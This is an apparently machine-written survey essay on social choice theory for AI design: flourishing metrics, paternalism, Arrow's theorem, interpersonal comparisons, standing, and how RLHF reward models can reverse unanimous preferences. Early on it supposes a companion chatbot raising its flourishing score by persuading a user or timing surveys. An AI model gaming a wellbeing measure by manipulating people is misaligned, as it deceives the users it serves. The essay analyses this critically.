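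Lehman's assumptions largely guarantee this result, as he recognises, so it isn't evidence about how real people respond to social media. It does illustrate why early data can mislead. A company that checked its engagement measure during the first phase would have found that it tracked flourishing well, and would have had no warning that this would change.

Replacing engagement with flourishing doesn't remove the danger. Lehman could read off the person's true level of flourishing in the simulation, but a machine in the real world would have to use something like VanderWeele's questions. A companion chatbot meant to raise Dora's answers could help her make friends. It could also persuade her that her friendships are as good as anyone's, or arrange for the survey to arrive after a pleasant conversation. If it did this to everyone, all the scores would rise and the change would pass a Pareto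 test based on them. Lehman suspects that this may be a fundamental limitation of optimising any fixed measure.

*Optimising for Flourishing* recommends combining surveys with behavioural and administrative records, and comparing people who use AI with people who abstain from it. Several kinds of evidence would be harder for a machine to distort than one. But records are ambiguous too. For example, sick leave may fall because employees are healthier or because they are afraid to stay at home. Using an imperfect measure to compare a few policies that people designed for other reasons is safer than letting a powerful system search millions of possibilities for the highest score. The highest score may well come from a flaw in the measure.

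### Who decides what is good for someone

A machine that promotes flourishing when people want something else can be accused of paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, take this objection seriously. Their "positive alignment" agenda calls for AI that actively supports flourishing as well as avoiding harm, but they want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. One user could choose a system that just follows instructions, and another could ask for one that holds her to her long-term goals. They compare this to hiring a doctor or a lawyer, whose judgment clients pay for while keeping the final decision.

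Lehman tries to build the same restraint into the goal. He proposes that machines practise a kind of love, which he defines as a skill, not a feeling. Following the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, he combines care for people's growth with respect for their wish to grow in their own way. He tested parts of this idea with a language model, which could roughly judge from written descriptions whether his simulated person was growing, a much easier task than knowing when to leave a real person alone.

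London and Heidari give more definite limits. They imagine two friends talking on an underground platform. One wants to go uptown but, distracted by the conversation, steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. Such interference is justified, they argue, only under four conditions:

- The helper knows what the other person would choose, given that person's own considered values.
- The person is unaware of a fact that would change their choice.
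- There is no way to inform them in time.
- The interference doesn't burden them more than the mistake would.

These conditions would rarely allow a chatbot to override its user, because a chatbot can nearly always tell the user what it knows. If Dora's companion predicts that she will lose touch with her friends, it can tell her and let her decide. It could also enforce a limit she set earlier, such as no conversations after midnight, because it would be acting on her considered choice.

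Letting users decide solves only part of the problem. Most people never change a default setting, so whoever sets the default will decide for them. Someone whose hopes have shrunk to fit her circumstances may choose a system that serves those smaller hopes. Defenders of positive alignment can fairly reply that no design is neutral, because a system built for engagement also steers people, and its developer usually doesn't tell them. This is a good argument for disclosing the goal and letting people change it, but it doesn't show that a developer's idea of flourishing should prevail when a user has understood and rejected it.

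A designer could therefore have a machine base its suggestions on a measure of flourishing but act only with the person's consent. Dora might hear what the all-day companion is likely to do to her friendships and choose it anyway. If the machine's success still depends on her relationship score, it will have an incentive to keep trying to change her mind, so her rejection of its advice has to count in its goal as well as in its instructions.

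## Who is counted, and whether gains can be compared between persons

Once the city has settled on a measure, it has one score for Dora and another for Emil. If a new chatbot would raise her score by 2 and lower his by 1, the city has to know whether two of Dora's points are worth more than one of Emil's. For decades economists tried to avoid such comparisons by using only each person's ranking of the options. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule meeting a few mild conditions can work from those rankings alone.

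### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting, the obvious way to combine rankings, fails even at dividing a cake. Suppose three people share 12 slices and each wants as many as possible. A majority prefers (7, 0, 5) to (6, 6, 0), because Persons 1 and 3 get more. A majority prefers (0, 5, 7) to (7, 0, 5), because Persons 2 and 3 get more. But a majority also prefers (6, 6, 0) to (0, 5, 7), because Persons 1 and 2 get more, so whichever division a machine selects, a majority prefers another.

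Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states his conditions as follows:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the collective ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
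- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting meets all of them except ordering.

In the proof, the Pareto principle helps to create the dictator. Suppose that a group's preference for X over Y prevails when everyone else prefers Y. Suppose also that its members rank four options in the order W, X, Y, Z, while everyone else puts W above X, Y above X and Y above Z. The social ranking then puts X above Y because of the group's power, and W above X and Y above Z because everyone agrees, so it must put W above Z. The others could rank W and Z either way, so by independence the group's preference for W over Z prevails whatever they think. Similar arguments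 extend the group's power to every pair.

A group whose unanimous preferences always determine the collective ranking can be split in two. Suppose one part ranks the options X, Y, Z, the other part Y, Z, X, and everyone outside the group Z, X, Y. The whole group prefers Y to Z, so Y ranks above Z collectively. If X also ranks above Z, the first part has prevailed against everyone else. If not, Y ranks above X, and the second part has prevailed against everyone else. Either way, a smaller group has all the power of the larger one. By the Pareto principle, everyone together is such a group, so repeated splitting ends with one person who has that power.

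A designer can avoid this result by giving up one of the conditions. For example, a machine that doesn't need a complete ranking can follow Pareto dominance alone and leave P, Q and R unranked. Requiring a complete ranking but allowing some inconsistency about ties doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that there must then be a group in which every member has a veto.

### What rankings leave out

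In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traces the problem to the exclusion of comparisons between people. Suppose one person wants a new clinic because it would save her life, and another opposes it because it would cost him a dollar in tax. Their rankings would be the same if the clinic only saved her a short walk and made him lose his home. A rule that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike.

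Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when the strength of each person's preferences is measured on a numerical scale, if the scales can't be compared between people. Arrow's independence condition requires the rule to rank any two options using only people's scores for those two. Changing the unit and starting point of a person's scale can turn scores of 10 and 7 into 1,000 and 0, so only their order carries any information.

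Comparisons between people remove the impossibility, and they can be quite crude. If a designer knows only who is worse off than whom, maximin already meets all the other conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information about welfare the most promising way out. The rules differ in how much of it they need:

| Rule | Comparison between persons | Changes of scale that don't affect its ranking |
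|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | None | Any change that keeps each person's own order |
| Nash product of gains over a benchmark | None | A separate unit and zero for each person |
| Maximin | Levels: who is worse off | Any change that keeps the order, if it is the same for everyone |
| Sum | Differences: who gains more | A separate zero for each person, but a common unit |

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that engineers of shared systems such as power grids use a table like this one. It says the engineers should first decide which comparisons they can justify, then choose a rule that needs no others, and report both decisions.

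The four policies show what happens if a designer gets the scales wrong. Suppose Persons 1 and 2 answered a questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 10 and Person 3 on a scale from 0 to 50, which multiplies Person 3's scores by 5. Or suppose Person 3's scale started at 5 instead of 0, which adds 5 to each of Person 3's scores.

| Person 3's scores | Pareto-optimal | Highest sum | Highest product | Best lowest level |
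|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | P, Q, R | Q (19) | R (160) | P (5) |
| Multiplied by 5 | P, Q, R | P (35) | R (800) | Q (7) |
| Increased by 5 | P, Q, R | Q (24) | Q (490) | Q (7) |

Multiplying Person 3's scores leaves the Pareto set unchanged and gives P the highest total, as in the earlier example of a tenfold error. Maximin now selects Q, because Person 3 no longer seems badly off there. The product still selects R, because multiplying one person's scores multiplies every option's product by the same number. Adding 5 instead doesn't change which option the sum selects, but maximin and the product then both select Q.

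The Nash bargaining solution avoids this problem because it uses gains over a benchmark. Adding 5 to Person 3's scores also raises that person's benchmark by 5, so the gains stay the same. But someone has to choose the benchmark. If every person would have 0 without the machine, R wins. If Person 1 would have 4 and the others 0, the products of the gains are 25 for P, 84 for Q and 80 for R, so Q wins and Person 1 gets two more points than under R.

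### Comparing two minds

Sen quotes the classic objection from a 1938 comment by Robbins: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Robbins told of a Brahmin who heard that utilitarians count everyone equally and answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed, but he knew of no observation that would prove the man wrong. In the example of the policies, accepting the Brahmin's claim would mean multiplying his scores by ten.

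Robbins's objection to comparing utility between persons was narrower than economists later made it. Mises Wire points out that he did not dismiss such comparisons as meaningless, and his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens by calling the practical implications of the dispute very slender. He argued that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is a moral assumption and not a scientific finding. A designer may accept this and still make the assumption, but should then say so.

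Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the weighted sum, replied that people compare welfare by imagining an exchange of places. On this view, Dora is worse off than Emil if it would be better to be Emil, with his circumstances and tastes, than to be Dora, with hers. Arrow illustrated the idea with an epitaph in which Martin Engelbrodde asks God for the mercy he would show God if their places were exchanged. Philosophers call these judgments extended preferences. If they also cover gambles over whose position one would occupy, they can be used to compare differences in welfare as well as levels.

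Comparisons between persons are objective only if everyone makes the same ones. Harsanyi thought well-informed people would, because tastes have causes such as biology and upbringing, and anyone shaped by the same causes would have the same tastes. John Broome objected that knowing what causes a preference doesn't make someone share it. A monk and a banker could each fully understand why the other likes his life and still disagree about whether it is better to be the monk or the banker.

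Sen's more modest reply is that we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost without having an exact scale. Rough comparisons can still settle a choice. If the designer knows only that one of Person 3's points is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 of anybody else's, Q has the highest total throughout that range. If the range is 1.5 to 2.5, Q has the highest total below 2 and R has the highest above 2. But R has a higher total than P at every value, so the designer can at least rule out P.

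Sen also reports the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that people could hardly understand one another's feelings without comparing them with their own. A designer could also compare people's circumstances instead of their feelings, since whether Dora can read or has enough to eat is easier to observe than how she feels about it. But the designer would then have to decide how much weight to give reading relative to eating.

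Ng (1997) defends comparing happiness itself between people. One unit he has proposed is the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. This unit would apply to everyone, but a person who notices finer differences would gain more units from the same improvement, which is close to what the Brahmin claimed.

### Giving everyone the same range

A designer who distrusts all these methods can rescale each person's scores to run from 0 (worst option) to 1 (best), as in the reply to the utility monster. The four policies' totals are then 2 for Q, 1.6 for R, 1.33 for P and 1 for S. These totals stay the same if Person 3's original scores are five times as high or start at 5, so such mistakes no longer matter.

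However, the method violates independence. Suppose the designer adds a policy T, with scores of 0, 0 and 5. Nobody would choose T, since P is better for two people and no worse for the third. But T extends the ranges of Persons 1 and 2 downwards, so the differences between their other options shrink. P now wins with a total of 2.21, against 2.18 for R and 2 for Q. Hall and colleagues give a similar example and warn that the method invites manipulation. Whoever draws up the list of options can weaken people's influence over the choice by adding an option that is terrible for them.

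The method favours people with little at stake, like the patient whose headache counted as much as another's agony, but this isn't always a fault. Sen points out that maximising the sum gives less income to someone who gets less enjoyment from each dollar because of a disability. Using a common range stops the machine from penalising her for this, but the machine still can't distinguish her from someone who cares very little which option is chosen.

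Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range still compares people, because it treats the step from worst to best as equally large for everyone. Many social choice theorists now say that rules can escape Arrow's theorem either by comparing welfare between people or by relaxing the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that these two routes are less separate than they seem, because a rule that uses "irrelevant" options compares people in some other way.

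### Ratings of happiness

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that surveys usually can't even show which of two groups is happier on average, although everyone answers the same question. Suppose everyone in one town is "pretty happy", while in a second town half the people are "not too happy" and half are "very happy". If the three answers count as 1, 2 and 3, the towns are equally happy. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, the second town is happier, and if they count as 1, 4 and 5, the first is. The survey records only the order of the answers, which is the same in all three cases.

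Researchers often fill this gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang show that this assumption establishes which group is happier only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount within both groups. Otherwise, stretching one end of the scale far enough reverses the result. They reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research, and their tests also suggested that groups differ in how they translate feelings into answers.

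One reply is to compare medians. Stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle, as Le-Yu Chen and colleagues point out in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2022). But a median doesn't show how everyone else fares. Of the four policies, Q has the highest median, 7 against 5 for P and R, and it would still have the highest if it reduced Person 3 to 0.

Another reply is that the reversals require people to use the scale in implausible ways. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that the lower people rate their job, marriage or home, the more likely they are to leave it, and that the relationship is nearly linear. If each point corresponds to about the same difference in behaviour, the gaps between points are probably not wildly uneven. This is good evidence for comparing large groups, where differences in how people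 use the scale partly cancel out, but much weaker evidence that one of Dora's points equals one of Emil's.

### Who has standing

The Pareto criterion doesn't require comparing people's gains on a common scale, but it does require specifying who must not be made worse off. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who builds an AI to follow society's values must decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these choices to the machine, because its answer would depend on whom it consulted. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

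Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive. Passengers want to arrive sooner, while everyone else would benefit from lower energy use. One study found that such a car's programming can change its energy efficiency by 13%. Driving faster is a Pareto improvement if only the passengers count, but not if people harmed by the car's emissions count too.

The same thing happens with other, larger groups. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and most voting systems exclude them, although parents may speak for them. If a robot that manages livestock counts only humans, any cruelty that makes meat cheaper could pass the Pareto test, but if it also counts the animals, it may have to free them.

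How people's values are measured can matter as much as whose values are counted. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, with annual discount rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit 50 years from now counts about 22 times as much as the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. A designer who picks one of these methods has therefore largely decided how the machine will treat the future. A designer who programs in a fixed theory such as utilitarianism faces a similar choice about whether to count future people.

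### People who exist under only one option

Future people also raise a problem that a list of who counts cannot solve. The Pareto test compares each person's level of wellbeing under one option with their own level under another, but someone who exists under only one option has no second level to compare. Suppose a policy leaves everyone else as they are but leads to the birth of Clara, who has a good life. The policy is a Pareto improvement only if existing is better for Clara than never existing, and many philosophers deny that this comparison makes sense.

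Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so before long the whole population consists of different people than it otherwise would have. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Suppose a machine can either conserve a resource or use it up. Conserving it gives a person alive now a flourishing level of 5 and a later person 8. Using it up gives the present person 6 and a different later person 2. If the machine compares only people who exist either way, using up the resource is a Pareto improvement, because the only such person goes from 5 to 6.

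The machine could count non-existence as a flourishing level of 0. Clara's birth would then be an improvement. But each later person would lose under the policy that prevents their birth, so neither policy would dominate the other. With many possible populations, almost every outcome would be Pareto-optimal.

A third method ignores who people are and compares the worst-off person under one policy with the worst-off person under the other, then the next worst off. Conservation wins both comparisons, the first by 5 to 2 and the second by 8 to 6. This seems the most sensible verdict, but it depends on comparing the welfare of different people, which the Pareto criterion was supposed to make unnecessary. The method also requires populations of equal size. If the sizes differ, a designer needs a theory of how to weigh the number of people against their quality of life, and faces impossibility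 theorems like those Eckersley relies on.

### Changing who counts

If a machine's decisions depend on who is counted, people have a reason to try to change who is counted. Suppose that Persons 1 and 2 persuade the designer to leave Person 3 off the list. Q, with levels of 10 and 7, now dominates P, R and S. The machine no longer takes into account the conflict between Person 3 and the others, so under a strict Pareto rule it moves the world from P to Q, and Person 3 loses three of their five points.

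*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes more violent methods. Suppose one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of all living humans, while its rival invests in weapons. The rival could kill everyone in the first country, and the AI would then follow the survivors' values. Past killings already have a similar effect. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nonhumans and future generations, and that genocide has left fewer of them to express those values.

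Adding people can work as well as removing them. Governments have used fertility policy and forced sterilisation to change the make-up of their populations, and anyone with enough hardware could copy an AI. If Person 3 is an AI and its owner makes three copies with the same scores, the sum selects P, with 30 against 29 for R and 25 for Q. This has the same effect as multiplying Person 3's weight by four. The copies don't affect maximin or the Pareto set, since neither depends on how many people have the same scores. But under a rule that permits only Pareto improvements, a single new AI with unusual preferences would have a veto.

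A designer could fix the list on a set date and keep counting the interests of people on it who later die. That would remove the reward for killing, but it would also exclude everyone born afterwards and encourage people to rush to create allies before that date. Not all changes to the list are abuses. The campaign for women's suffrage changed who counted, just as voter suppression does. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell such cases apart, and that they can't derive it from society's combined values, because those values depend on who is already on the list.

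## Whether training on human judgments preserves unanimous preferences

Language models already depend on a list of people who count, because developers train them on the judgments of particular people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these judges, or annotators, compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model to their choices, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Arrow's theorem implies that no way of combining the judges' rankings can meet all his conditions. A reward model can violate even unanimity, the condition that looks easiest to satisfy. It can fit the judges' choices as well as its design allows and still score response B above response A when every judge prefers A.

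### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a judge chooses A over B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developer looks for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable. This means minimising a loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of

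ln(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

Suppose five judges compare every pair among three responses. Three judges rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If the model can give each response any score, the scores that minimize the loss are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. B scores highest, although three of the five judges prefer A to B.

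This happens because, when the training loss is at its minimum, each response's average predicted chance of winning equals the share of comparisons it won. The scores therefore rank the responses by that share, which is 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. It favours broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower majority support. The ranking also depends on which responses the developer includes. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two. Adding a reworded copy of C would raise B's share of wins to 80% and leave A's at 60%, although nobody's opinion had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies.

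The Borda count preserves unanimous preferences if each judge ranks the responses consistently. All five judges prefer B to C, so any judge who puts C above A must also put B above A. B therefore does at least as well as C against every other response, and it beats C in every direct comparison.

The next stage of training can weaken this result. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Under this penalty, the optimal model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Suppose the factor is e^score, and C was originally ten times as likely as B. B's score is 1.55 higher than C's, so training makes B 4.7 times as likely relative to C as it was before. The model still produces C about twice as often as B, even though all five judges prefer B.

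### How a linear reward can overrule every judge

A real reward model must also score responses that no judge has seen, so it can't store a separate score for each one. Instead, it computes the score from the response's features, which are numbers representing its content. In the simplest case, a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can violate unanimity. For the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses, there are sets of responses and judges where every judge prefers response A to response B, but the best-fitting linear model scores B higher. A linear model could avoid this. In the proof, each judge's ranking follows from a weighted sum of the same features the model uses, so a model that copied any one judge would respect every unanimous preference.

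Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use a small example to explain the failure. It has one judge, three responses and two features, and the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1:

| Response | Features | Value to the judge | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
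| Y | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The judge ranks response X first, Y second and Z third. The weights that minimise the loss are about 0.998 and 0.055, but they rank Z above Y. Their total loss is 1.34, while any weights that reproduce the judge's ranking give at least 1.49.

Because the weights are limited, putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. X differs from the other two responses mainly in the first feature, so putting most of the weight there makes the model much more confident about two of the three comparisons. Y and Z are so similar that their comparison adds about 0.7 to the loss whatever the weights are. The total loss is therefore lower when the model is confident about X, even if it ranks Y and Z the wrong way round.

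Without the limit, a model trained on only one judge's comparisons could keep increasing its weights until it got all three right with great confidence. Disagreement between judges also limits the weights. If some judges prefer X to Z and others prefer Z to X, a large gap between the two responses' scores increases the loss on one group's judgments, whichever response scores higher. When the disputed comparisons cover every combination of features, none of the weights can grow indefinitely.

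Ge and colleagues' construction shows how this can fail to preserve a unanimous preference. Suppose two judges value both features equally, while a third wants as little as possible of the first and doesn't care about the second. Three responses have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first two judges rank them in that order, and the third ranks them in reverse. The scores that best fit these rankings are evenly spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0, and a linear model can produce them only by giving the second feature no weight.

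Now suppose each response also has a close copy, and the copy of the last one has features (−0.01, 0.02). All three judges prefer this copy to the original. For two of them, the gain in the second feature outweighs the loss in the first, and the third prefers less of the first. But the model still gives nearly all its weight to the first feature, so it scores the copy lower than the original.

In both examples, the model reverses a preference between two nearly identical responses. Such a reversal can be harmful, because responses with similar features can differ in ways that matter a great deal. For example, two answers about a medicine might differ only in whether they contain the word "not".

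### Larger models and more balanced data

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for a reward that is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on its parameters. In both cases, three judges and two features are enough for it to fail.

The proofs use so many disputed responses that fitting them takes up all the model's flexibility. For a polynomial of degree d, the construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10. The judges disagree about every pair except one, and the model gets that pair wrong. A more flexible polynomial could handle the same responses correctly, but it would fail on some larger set. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of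 network behind current language models.

Changing the data can make even a linear model preserve unanimous preferences. Each comparison has a direction (the mix of features in which the two responses differ) and a size (how far apart they are). Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and are all the same size, provided that at least two judges have different values. This holds even for pairs of responses not in the data. If the model's weights went against a preference that all the judges shared, turning them towards that preference would reduce the loss for every judge.

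Hollender and Kraiczy found a counterexample in which comparisons cover all directions evenly, but training still fails to preserve a unanimous preference because comparisons in some directions are larger than in others. A developer can correct the sizes by rescaling each comparison. Covering all directions evenly is much harder when there are hundreds of features, and might require giving some comparisons extra weight or collecting new ones.

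### Enforcing unanimity

Another approach is to make unanimity a constraint instead of relying on the loss to preserve it. Ge and colleagues build a ranking from the top down. For each place, they consider responses in order of how many others they beat by majority vote, and choose the first one that some linear model could put there while respecting all unanimous preferences. This works if each judge's ranking is linear, which a developer can't easily check.

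Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption by adding a correction to each response's linear score. Suppose three responses differ in a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear model can rank them only in that order or in reverse, so it cannot match judges who all put the middle response first and the third second. With a weight of 1, the scores are also 0, 1 and 2, and adding 1.001 to the middle response's score puts it just ahead of the third. The method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and, where majority preferences form cycles, as many of them as possible.

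These corrections don't help with a new response, because nobody has calculated a correction for it. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which penalises the linear part for every pair it ranks wrongly, even if this requires larger corrections. The developer can then use the linear part without the corrections.

They tested these methods on rankings from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each group, five people ranked four statements. In each trial, the researchers combined 500 groups and fitted linear models to 768 features of the 2,000 statements. The table shows how often the fitted models reversed the groups' preferences.

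| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections, then discarded | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Penalty for wrongly ranked pairs | 0.44% | 1.72% |

This is evidence that violations of unanimity can occur with real preferences and may be fairly rare. The majority figures are harder to interpret, because the Borda count also overrules some majorities, as it did when it put B above A. The percentages come from the rankings the researchers used to fit the models, so they don't show how well the repair works on new statements. They also come from a simple model built for research. Developers often train the features together with the final weights, which could make violations more or less common than in this test. The mathematical proofs show that violations are possible, but not how often they occur in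 deployed systems.

### Judges that are people and judges that are principles

Hundreds of people rarely agree unanimously, so a guarantee that covers only unanimous preferences may matter little in practice. Halpern and colleagues reply that ignoring a unanimous preference means ignoring the clearest possible signal of agreement. Hollender and Kraiczy instead treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the judges, as developers could do with constitutional AI, and unanimity is common with only two or three judges.

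The mathematics is the same in both cases, but a violation means something different in each. If a reward model gives the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful, no positive weights on the two principles could justify that ranking. This is the same mistake as choosing S over P among the four policies. A developer could avoid it by training a separate score for each principle and combining the scores with positive weights, as in some of the adjustable models described earlier, provided each score is correct.

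If the judges are people, a reversed preference isn't necessarily a loss of welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observed that annotators usually judge answers by a standard, not by anyone's welfare. Respecting the judges' unanimous preferences also doesn't guarantee protection for anyone else. For example, if none of the judges notices that a joke insults a particular group, training a language model to tell it could make people in that group worse off.

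### The same votes with different welfare

Respecting unanimity also leaves open what to do when judges disagree. A developer who wants to maximise the sum of welfare needs to know how strongly people prefer one response to another. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine how much a developer can learn about this from comparisons. They assume that each judge has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses A over B with probability

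σ(β(u(A) − u(B)))

where β measures how consistently people choose. At β = 10, someone whose utility is 0.1 higher for A than for B chooses A 73% of the time. Consider two populations with this value of β:

| Population | Preferences | Comparisons won by A | Average utility of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | Everyone prefers A by 0.034 | 58.5% | +0.034 |
| Divided | 80% prefer A by 0.1, 20% prefer B by 1 | 58.5% | −0.12 |

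If each judge makes one comparison, the developer sees the same votes in both cases. But A has the higher average utility in the united population, and B in the divided one. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not help the developer tell the two populations apart.

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by a method's distortion. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 5 means that for some population the method gets only a fifth of what was possible. They prove that with one comparison per judge, every method has a distortion of at least

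(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 5 when β = 10. The table gives their bounds for large β, with and without a limit on how far training can move the language model from its original behaviour.

| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most of the order of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, or has no bound |
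| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

The bounds get worse as people choose more consistently, because inconsistency contains information about how strong their preferences are. People who care little about a choice often vary their answers. If someone always chooses A, we can't tell whether A is slightly or vastly better.

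The limit makes RLHF much worse because it forces the language model to spread its probability over several responses according to their scores. The sizes of the gaps between scores then matter, and the judges' disagreements have distorted those gaps. The distortion is either exponential or unbounded, depending on how the developer selects pairs for comparison. Without the limit, the model can always produce the response with the highest score, so it only matters which response ranks first.

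These are worst cases, and RLHF could do much better with typical populations. A developer with complete rankings can also ask which voting rule works best on average. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, assume that each voter's utilities come independently from the same distribution, which treats all the options alike. They prove that with many voters it is then best to give each place in a ranking a fixed number of points. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best points for four options depend on the goal:

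| Goal | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Nash product | 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0 |

The top row is the Borda count, which reward models implicitly use, so their rule is a good one for maximizing the sum under these conditions. The points for the Nash product leave a larger gap between last place and the place above it, because the product falls sharply when someone does badly. But the assumption that the options are alike excludes populations such as the divided one, in which the people who prefer B do so much more strongly than those who prefer A.

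### A game between two language models

Nash learning from human feedback, which has the best bound in Gölz and colleagues' table, does not assign each response a single score. It sets up a game in which two versions of a language model each produce a response, and the version whose response more judges prefer wins. Training aims for a version that no other can beat more than half the time.

In the example with five judges, this version always produces A, because A beats both B and C by three votes to two. If the majorities form a cycle, as in the three-way division of the cake, the best version mixes its responses. If all the majorities are the same size, it offers each of the three divisions a third of the time.

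In its ideal form, Nash learning also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers B to C, a version that sometimes produced C would lose to an otherwise identical version that produced B instead. This guarantee applies directly to what the language model does, unlike the one for the Borda count. But it requires the developer to know how every response would fare against every other, and to be able to adjust the probability of each response separately. A real system has to estimate the judges' preferences, has limited flexibility, and is penalized for moving too far from the original model, so it could still violate a unanimous preference.

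Nash learning also does not reveal how much people care. With only two responses, it always produces A for the divided population, even though B has the higher average utility. Its guarantee for average utility is the best any method can have with one comparison per judge, but at β = 10 it still allows a loss of about four fifths of the highest achievable average.

### What judges would have to be asked

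Goals that favour equality need even more information. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same total utility. For two people, the Nash product, which multiplies their utilities, is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. But when developers ask each judge only one question, people who are all indifferent and people who are evenly split between strong opposing preferences both produce an even split of the votes, so developers can't distinguish them.

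Asking each judge two questions that offer much the same choice can distinguish a group of indifferent judges from one split evenly between A and B. If indifferent judges answer each question by tossing a coin, about a quarter will choose A twice, a quarter will choose B twice, and half will choose each once. In the divided group, half the judges will choose A twice and the other half will choose B twice. The developer has to record which answers came from the same person, because the two groups look identical when their answers are pooled.

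Halpern and colleagues report that two research groups have proved more general results of this kind. When utilities are linear in the features, and under some further conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to work out how many people have each set of values. A developer could then maximise the sum, the Nash product or the welfare of the worst-off person. The conditions matter because, for example, a judge's second answer provides no new information if it simply repeats the first. The survey also mentions that developers could learn more about the strength of judges' preferences by asking for the best of three responses, or by recording how long judges take to decide.

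Knowing how each person would answer every question would still not settle how to compare one person's utility with another's. The Bradley-Terry model with the same β for everyone assumes that people who choose equally consistently care equally strongly. It therefore treats a decisive person as having stronger preferences than a hesitant one, although they may differ only in temperament. Choices between responses also reveal only differences in utility, not the levels required for maximin. The linear models supply these levels by assuming that a response whose features are all zero has a utility of zero for everyone.

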